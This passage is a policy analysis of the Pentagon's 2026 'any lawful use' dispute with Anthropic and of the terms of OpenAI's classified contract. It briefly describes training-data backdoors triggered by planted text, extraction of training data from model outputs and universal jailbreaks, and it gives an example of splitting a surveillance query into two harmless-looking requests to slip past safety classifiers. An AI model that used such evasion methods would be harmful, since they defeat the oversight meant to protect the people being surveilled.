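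The official's answer has merit. A prototype agreement exists to find out whether something works, and general test scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle military logistics or intelligence. The Pentagon can learn that only by trying the models on those tasks, preferably with the companies' engineers taking part. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, did not object to experiments, but he wanted the office to say plainly that it would test the models with the companies. He thought operational use required both the companies' results and the government's own tests.

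Khlaaf accepted that some research projects can do without such testing, but not projects aimed at "critical national security challenges". She said proper evaluation usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards, and the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. She also argued that experiments carry risks. If a company trains a model further on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers. An attacker could also plant material in the public text that developers train on, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. Even clerical uses worried her, because small errors in routine documents can accumulate and affect intelligence or operational decisions.

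The Pentagon's answer is reasonable for prototypes, but staff were already using frontier models outside prototypes. Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir. In its July announcement, the AI office said it was giving military staff access to generative models through an Army platform and Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The promise to assess models during prototyping came late for those uses. Anthropic had passed demanding security reviews, but those mainly concern whether a company can be trusted with secrets and whether a system protects its data, so a model can pass them and still give wrong answers.

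Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it tests its models rigorously and cited an international certification and public rankings. The other three companies did not respond. The Pentagon may have run undisclosed tests, but outsiders could not tell from its reply.

### What each side gained, and how far each depends on the other

The Pentagon learned early what the next models could do and gained access to people who knew how to use them. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment also provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The companies gained test data and an understanding of military problems that a competitor without an agreement would struggle to match.

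The prototypes could make the Pentagon more dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic announced that it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning it would train its models further on examples from the military. The Pentagon would then have a tool adapted to its work that only Anthropic could supply. Anthropic also told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Without them, the Pentagon can't modify the model itself or move it to another supplier. The Pentagon had already signed with all four companies when, as Trope recounts, it published a guide in August 2025 to help its contracting officers obtain the rights needed to change military AI systems with or without the supplier's help.

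Having four suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, at least for office work. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, had 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Someone who drafts memos there with one model can usually switch to another the next day. Switching is harder on a classified network, where the Pentagon must certify each new model and an integrator may have to rebuild and retest the software around it.

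The companies depended on the Pentagon mainly for security clearances and access to classified networks. These were worth far more to them than $2 million, and the government could withdraw them. In the fall of 2025, while discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses".

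## January and February 2026: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that extended the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic to every AI supplier (Department of War, 2026). He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic accepted most of what this required but refused the rest. On February 27, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

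### The January memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in a paragraph on the meaning of "Responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then, the Pentagon had mostly used the term for testing AI systems and checking them throughout their working life. Hegseth used it to require that models have no ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully, and that they be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

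The procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the second requirement as covering technical safeguards as well as contract wording. On that reading, the Pentagon should avoid a model that its developer has trained to refuse some lawful requests, even if the contract contains no usage limits.

Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas with "blockers", and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. There is a good argument for hurrying. If approval takes a year and a frontier model is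 out of date in months, soldiers will always have an old one, while a rival army may not wait for similar approval.

Tillipman objects that Hegseth treats oversight as an obstacle. She said in Kirkland's article *Professor* (2026) that once "any lawful use" is the standard term, "Oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." An official who wants the right to audit a supplier, or to make it test its model, has to argue for that right in each contract. Tillipman also pointed out that the memorandum has no substitute for the checks the board may waive and makes "model objectivity" a main purchasing criterion without defining the term.

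The Pentagon's own checks were getting weaker, although it could argue that the clause limits only what suppliers may forbid and lets the Pentagon make those checks as strict as it likes. According to War on the Rocks, the office responsible for the Pentagon's AI assurance lost staff to a buyout program, and the operational testing office, which Hegseth had already halved, dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The new board's power to waive requirements might extend to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, because the directive is policy, not statute. The Pentagon soon cited that same policy as a reason Anthropic needed no written limit.

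### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He had taken over its AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contained 25 pages of things he couldn't do, including using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He thought such a contract might suit an insurance company but not an army, and he set out to renegotiate with every model provider.

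The fullest account of the talks is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It draws on emails from December 4 to March 4, in which Michael and Amodei argued over the issues and traded draft contract language. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It presumably agreed to allow strike planning, since neither remaining restriction covers it.

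In his emails, Amodei gave practical reasons for both. He wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email on January 15, Amodei said the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

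Michael found the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei replied that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not meet his concern. Each side also suspected the other's motives. Michael believed Anthropic was leaking the talks to win over OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked the president. Financial disclosures show that Michael had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. An Anthropic employee's question to Palantir about Claude's part in a January military raid made the distrust worse.

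### Is a limit agreed in advance a veto?

Michael made the government's case in public that February. Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and the military complies, he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In his view, a company that adds its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making a decision that belongs to elected officials. He did want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". He also argued, on practical grounds, that nobody can foresee every exception a department of three million people will need.

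This argument is serious because voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off money for a program, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier had its own list of prohibited uses, an officer would have to know which company's rules applied to which tool. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that in February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's policy was therefore, in practice, the policy for all frontier AI on those networks. Michael later described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they depended on one company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

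But a veto is a power to block a particular decision when it comes up, whereas a usage limit is a term that the buyer can read before signing and can decline. Setting such a limit does not give a company command of the military. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov under both limits since March 2025. In its first ruling on the dispute, the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

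An agreed limit comes closer to a veto if the buyer has no other supplier. That was partly true in February, when a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The Pentagon had created this dependence by putting only one model on its classified systems, and Amodei was offering to keep supplying Claude during a changeover. The dependence was therefore a good reason to bring in other suppliers quickly, which the Pentagon was already trying to do.

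In practice, "any lawful use" also moves the decision from the company to the executive branch, and leaves less of it to Congress than Michael suggested. Tillipman points out that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the moment of use, and that a contractor who disagrees can usually get a remedy only months or years later. The executive branch may well be the right place for the decision, but many of the limits there are policies that it can rewrite.

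### The disputed phone call

A limit would also work like a veto if the supplier could decide during an operation whether to make an exception. Michael says Anthropic asked for this power at a meeting on December 4, 2025. He had described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human to stop it. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's side said it might allow an exception, but that he should phone the company each time he needed one.

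Anthropic said it was "patently false" that it wanted officials to seek permission to intercept missiles. A company spokesman told Albergotti (2026), for *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that every version of Anthropic's proposed contract language allowed missile defense. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm what he had heard.

In a March 2 memorandum justifying the supply-chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he meant the December conversation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

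Nobody outside the room can settle what was said. If Anthropic suggested a phone call, it was a bad idea, and Michael was right to reject it. But even on his account, the call was a way around one of Anthropic's limits, and the company soon went further. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had granted an exception for lasers that defend a base against a drone swarm and had accepted the need for automation in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. By late February, the remaining dispute was about other things. In any case, Anthropic could not have delayed an interception, because it had no control over models already on the Pentagon's networks.

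One source told Axios that developers don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, which makes the models harder to certify than a metal part that must withstand a certain heat. The exception for missile defense complicates Anthropic's argument about reliability, because an automated system that can shoot down a drone swarm might also fire on a passenger plane. Michael wrote to Amodei that "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive."

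Anthropic's limit is still defensible. When missiles are 90 seconds away, the alternative to an imperfect machine may be no defense at all, but in most strikes it is a trained officer with time to think. The limit therefore depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, a judgment armed forces make all the time, and not just on the software. The Pentagon could reasonably want to make that judgment itself after its own tests. It would be better placed to do so if it had not cut the office that runs those tests, or if it had accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make such systems more reliable.

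### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute in court. But he said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

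Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War (Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat*, 2026). The government would declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the two limits. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that whether the law allows this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities don't clearly favor either side. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the law to "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government,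 *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

Amodei called the threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it "inherently contradictory", since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was indispensable. The Pentagon could believe both that Claude was essential and that Anthropic might withdraw it. But only compulsion would address that worry, because excluding the company would guarantee the loss the Pentagon feared.

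The threats were also useful against other companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating over classified work at the time, and one of Axios' sources acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for those talks. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, also saw a show of strength. She thought the Pentagon feared that accepting Anthropic's terms would set a precedent, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

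In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said on February 26 that the Pentagon had made "some very good concessions". It would acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons, and it had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. It would not write down the two prohibitions themselves. Michael said law and policy already barred both uses, and added that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

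Michael's description of both uses as already illegal or against policy was too strong. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and he told Pirate Wires a week later that the Pentagon wanted them. If his description had been accurate, a written limit would have barely restricted the Pentagon. His better argument, also given to CBS, was that the United States must be ready for what China does and should not promise a company in writing that it won't defend itself. That is a reason to keep the option open, but in making it he conceded that Anthropic's limit would have restricted what the Pentagon could do.

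Amodei refused the same day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. If the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, he said, the company would keep Claude available for as long as necessary and help the Pentagon change suppliers.

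### "As appropriate" and data for sale

Anthropic said that the Pentagon's latest language came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The phrase at issue was "as appropriate". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, cites Michael for the wording of one draft clause, in which the Pentagon promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". The Pentagon could then avoid the promise by deciding that an override was not appropriate, perhaps because an enemy might hijack it. Such flexibility is normal in military policy, including Directive 3000.09, but in a contract meant to bind the Pentagon, it would have let the Pentagon decide when its obligations applied.

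On the morning of February 27, Anthropic heard that the Pentagon would make a major concession on these phrases, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. The two sides may also have been close to agreeing on weapons. Anthropic considered and rejected a proposal to keep Claude in cloud data centers and out of the weapons themselves, because a model in a distant data center could still make battlefield decisions and send instructions to a drone over a network.

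By that afternoon, the main obstacle was surveillance. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as phone locations and web browsing histories, according to The Decoder's account of reporting in *The New York Times*. *The Atlantic* also listed questions people ask chatbots, search histories and card payments, all of which an analyst could cross-reference. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying on foreign targets inside the United States. In return, Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data, but the Pentagon refused.

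In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase exactly matched the use that worried the company most, and he found the request "very suspicious", according to techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*. Much of this account comes from Anthropic's chief executive or unnamed sources, but Michael's interview supports the outline because he defended the military's use of such data.

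He argued in defense that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet "at mass scale", so they can hardly object when the Pentagon does. He said the Pentagon used commercial data to adapt its AI and to build better intelligence profiles, and that mass surveillance was "not our business". A strict ban could block legitimate work, such as an analyst's search for a foreign agent's contacts near a military base, because commercial datasets mix foreigners with Americans. But the comparison with AI companies is weak, because a company that scrapes the web can't use what it learns to detain people or revoke their security clearances.

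Amodei was largely right about the law. According to Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, intelligence agencies may use commercial databases to analyze Americans and do not count this as surveillance. The Pentagon could therefore keep a promise to obey every surveillance law and still do what Anthropic feared. Turning purchased records on millions of people into individual profiles once required many analysts, but a frontier model could do much of that work automatically.

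The government's democratic argument is also strongest here. Congress had considered a ban on buying such data but had not passed one, and Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to accept part of that ban by contract. But the company was refusing only to let its own product analyze the data, not trying to stop the purchases or analysis with other software. A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposed a compromise in which the Pentagon keeps final authority over lawful use, safeguards built into the model serve as a backstop, and democratic institutions set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is a sensible long-term arrangement, but it didn't give the negotiators an agreement they could sign that Friday.

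### The orders of February 27 and early March

President Trump published a post against Anthropic at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline and while the two sides were still talking. He had told Hegseth that morning that the post was already prepared, according to The Decoder. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

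Talks continued after the post. Near the deadline, Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was meeting with his leadership team and wanted more time. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

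The formal designation came later and was narrower. Hegseth signed it on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation barred the company from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for the Pentagon's national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of them were unaffected. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. Anthropic sued on March 9, and two courts later judged whether the orders were legal.

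Negotiations continued after the designation. Anthropic's court filings include a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei, after seeing the company's last draft, "I think we are very close here." He announced the next day that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. It fits better with a contract dispute in which the two sides had only a few phrases left to settle. By then the Pentagon also had less need to settle them, because OpenAI had agreed to a classified deal on the night of February 27.

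## February and March 2026: the terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI negotiated its classified deal in about three days and had an agreement by the night of February 27. On February 26, the day before Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He said he would ask for a contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

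OpenAI has published two paragraphs of the contract and two sentences added on March 2. The published wording lets the Pentagon do almost anything the law permits. OpenAI's better protections are technical, and the terms that govern them are secret.

### The weapons clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The contract language printed below them is looser. It allows the Pentagon to use the AI "for all lawful purposes", which is an "any lawful use" clause in slightly different words. It prohibits using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

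That condition removes most of the prohibition. Suppose the Pentagon wanted a model to choose targets for armed drones with no further human decision. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, found no statute that specifically covers autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. Once the drones passed the directive's reviews, nothing would require human control, so the contract's prohibition wouldn't apply. Using drones that hadn't passed would already violate Pentagon policy.

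Under the clause, the Pentagon would breach its contract with OpenAI if it broke its own directive, which would give OpenAI grounds for complaint that outsiders lack. But the Pentagon can waive the directive's reviews or rewrite the directive. The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions for which the same laws and policies already require human approval.

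The paragraph ends with a statement that, under the directive, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, read this as a description of the directive that creates no new duty. A court might treat "must" as binding, but even then OpenAI would have secured only a right to testing. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described everything after "all lawful use" as "not really operative except as window dressing", and Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, agreed.

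### Surveillance before and after March 2

The February text on surveillance was weaker than it looked. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other laws and directives. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* identifies three problems with this wording. First, monitoring subject to almost any constraint is no longer "unconstrained". Second, data that anyone can buy may not count as "private information". Third, "as consistent with these authorities" ties the ban to the same body of law that the government relies on when it buys such data.

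OpenAI's staff made matters worse when they tried to explain the clause. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Transformer notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying datasets, but said the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance, without saying where it did so.

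By then, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract. He told employees that the company had been wrong to rush the deal out and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The first new sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This was an improvement because it explicitly covers commercial data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had collapsed three days earlier.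 Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, called the new text a significant improvement on surveillance but pointed out that it did nothing about weapons.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep the tools from the agencies analyzing intelligence for the war with Iran. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't a neutral source. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, also thought a real exclusion would be in the contract rather than in a tweet.

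The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The contract doesn't contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has traditionally run both Cyber Command and the NSA.

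It is unclear when the new language took effect. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed it. In September, an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but the company did not release the text.

### A hostile reading, word by word

Carson thought the March language could be "a new and welcome limitation" if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. He then played an "evil" Pentagon general counsel looking for ways around it, in a post that thezvi reproduces. In one example, an analyst asks the model who went to the mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The answer would come from phone locations and travel records the Pentagon had already bought.

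The evil counsel starts with "surveillance". The contract cites FISA, which concerns intercepting communications. The analyst only searches data that the government acquired lawfully, so on this reading the search isn't surveillance. "Tracking" is harder to avoid, but it suggests following a particular person over time, and the analyst searches once and names nobody. "Monitoring" also suggests something ongoing. The counsel concludes that none of the three words covers the search, and that the Pentagon can go on running such searches with a much better tool.

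The argument about "surveillance" is the weakest part. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract uses only the word "surveillance". The contract also lists the use of purchased data as one way of carrying out the prohibited activity. That phrase would be meaningless if searching purchased data could never count, and courts try to avoid such readings. The argument about single searches is stronger. The Pentagon could accept that tracking a named American through purchased location data for months is prohibited, which gives the phrase a meaning, and still say that the Tulsa search is allowed.

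Tillipman found another gap in the word "intentionally". If the analyst was looking for a foreign agent, the Pentagon could say that the Americans on the list were incidental to the search. Intelligence agencies have long used this argument to keep Americans' communications that they pick up while targeting foreigners. The ban also covers only "U.S. persons", a term that in FISA includes citizens and permanent residents but generally not people on temporary visas, so it may not protect everyone who lives in the country.

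A few more words would rule out most of this reading. The contract could prohibit "any search or analysis of data about people in the United States, including a single search that names nobody in advance, however the government obtained the data". It could add that the ban applies whether or not those people were the intended target. It should say "the Department shall not" instead of "the Department understands", since Carson's counsel would argue that a statement of understanding is weaker than a promise. The opening reference to applicable laws should make clear that the ban applies in addition to them.

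Wording this strict would also block some legitimate counterintelligence work, so the Pentagon would probably want exceptions, perhaps for court-approved searches. Negotiating those would have taken longer than a weekend. But the two sides could at least have defined "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring", because the dispute was about what such words cover.

### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

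OpenAI says the Pentagon's use of its models must meet the standards in force when they signed the contract, even if the government later changes its laws or policies. When asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that courts would read "applicable law" to include changes made after signing. Their strongest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later. Companies that want to fix the law at a certain date usually write a "freezing clause", which is most common in international investment contracts. Such a clause would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

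Some of their other cases fit less well. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost their lifetime railroad passes because Congress had since banned free travel. A contract can't require something that a later law forbids. The worry about OpenAI's contract is instead that a later law or policy will permit more. The Pentagon could still keep a promise to do less than the new law allowed, and such a promise wouldn't stop Congress from legislating. *Winstar* itself supports this point, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks when Congress changed the rules.

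OpenAI could probably have obtained a binding promise tied to the law as it stood in February 2026, but the published text doesn't contain one. OpenAI's best evidence that later rule changes wouldn't apply is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023. Courts often prefer a specific clause to a general one, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that this makes OpenAI's reading plausible for the directive. But the contract gives no date for "applicable law" or "Department policy" in the ban on weapons. Carson thinks courts would apply the current version of each law unless the contract explicitly said otherwise.

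This became a practical question in June 2026, when the president ordered an update to the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, it gains little, because locking in the current rules on weapons and surveillance would keep them from getting looser but wouldn't close the gaps that worried Anthropic.

### Four protections outside the wording

OpenAI says it relies on much more than the contract's clauses. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs its own safeguards, has security-cleared staff "in the loop", and can terminate the contract. The company argues that other developers had reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a serious argument because a filter might stop a drone or a database search in real time, which a contract term can't do.

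Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's models off the weapons themselves. This rules out weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their connection, which are an important type of autonomous weapon. OpenAI says its contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device, but a model in a data center can direct a drone over a network. Anthropic rejected a cloud-only compromise for this reason. Running models in the cloud doesn't detect breaches, but it gives OpenAI a place to put filters and keep records.

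Of the four protections, only those filters could stop a prohibited use as it happens. OpenAI calls its safeguards a "safety stack" and says it has full discretion over them, including the right to run and update classifiers, programs that check requests for prohibited uses. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But the contract also allows all lawful purposes, and she asks which term prevails if a filter blocks something lawful. Hegseth's January memorandum demanded models free of usage constraints, which suggests that the Pentagon would expect the lawful-purposes term to prevail. Altman didn't sound sure of his rights when he told employees he hoped the quality of the models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

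Technical safeguards also have limits. According to Transformer, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that they could find "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for every system they tested. An analyst might not need a jailbreak. They could split the Tulsa search into two requests, one for device numbers near an address and another to match those numbers to bookings, without mentioning Americans or a mosque in either.

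The clause that The Intercept describes gives the OpenAI engineers placed inside the military the job of helping it install and use the system, which is different from auditing it. The engineers might notice what a filter misses, but a few people can't watch a department with more than two million service members, and secrecy rules might keep them from telling uncleared executives what they had seen. The lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would let the engineers play a meaningful part in sensitive work. Any power to audit may be in the contract's redacted "System Oversight" section.

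The right to terminate doesn't help OpenAI detect a breach, and termination comes after the harm. OpenAI says it could terminate "as with any contract", but Tillipman notes that government suppliers usually have to keep working during a dispute. HigherGov lists OpenAI's deal as a prototype agreement, so OpenAI's right to leave depends on the termination terms the two sides negotiated, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI would also have to be willing to leave a customer that had just tried to exclude Anthropic from all government business.

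### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, the government released a version of OpenAI's contract that seemed to undercut the company's account of its safeguards. The document, P00003, calls for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept reported that a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

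OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The Pentagon, like OpenAI, says that the document was a draft and that the final contract has no such provision. The correct version does not appear to have become public.

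OpenAI may well be right, because contracts go through many drafts and a records office can release the wrong one. However, the outlet had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked "draft". The February 27 amendment might settle the question, but the government redacted all the text in the amendment's section on mission models.

The request isn't surprising, because the public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for air strikes, which would make it useless to a targeting officer. Heidy Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model trained to refuse less, with separate OpenAI filters still checking requests. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, so OpenAI may have to defend its safeguards again whenever the agreement comes up for amendment.

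### How the terms compare with Anthropic's

| Term | What Anthropic had | What Anthropic refused | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Uses allowed by a military usage policy | "All lawful uses" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Written acknowledgment of existing policy; human oversight, with an override "as appropriate" | A ban only where law or policy already requires human control |
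| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance; definition not public | Written acknowledgment of existing law | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance; no definition in the published text |
| Purchased data on Americans | Not public | Freedom for the Pentagon to analyze it | In the ban since March 2, though lawyers dispute how much it covers |
| Military intelligence agencies | Allowed some intelligence work | Anthropic offered the NSA use on FISA material | No use without a new agreement, OpenAI says; clause not public |
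| Where the model runs | Classified networks, through partners' platforms | Cloud only, as one proposal | Cloud only, OpenAI says; clause not public |
| Filters | Software that scores requests but can't block them | Not public | OpenAI runs and updates them, it says; clause not public |
| Company staff | Sources disagree on what they could see | Not public | Engineers inside the military; oversight terms redacted |
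| Right to terminate | Not public | Not public | OpenAI says it has one; clause not public |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is wrong on the published wording, because Anthropic had two outright bans and OpenAI's are conditional. OpenAI had a better case on technical safeguards than its critics thought. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that Anthropic's filter for national security customers couldn't block anything and that the company had no direct view of military use. thezvi had written in March that Anthropic also had filters that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, it can see and stop things that Anthropic could not.

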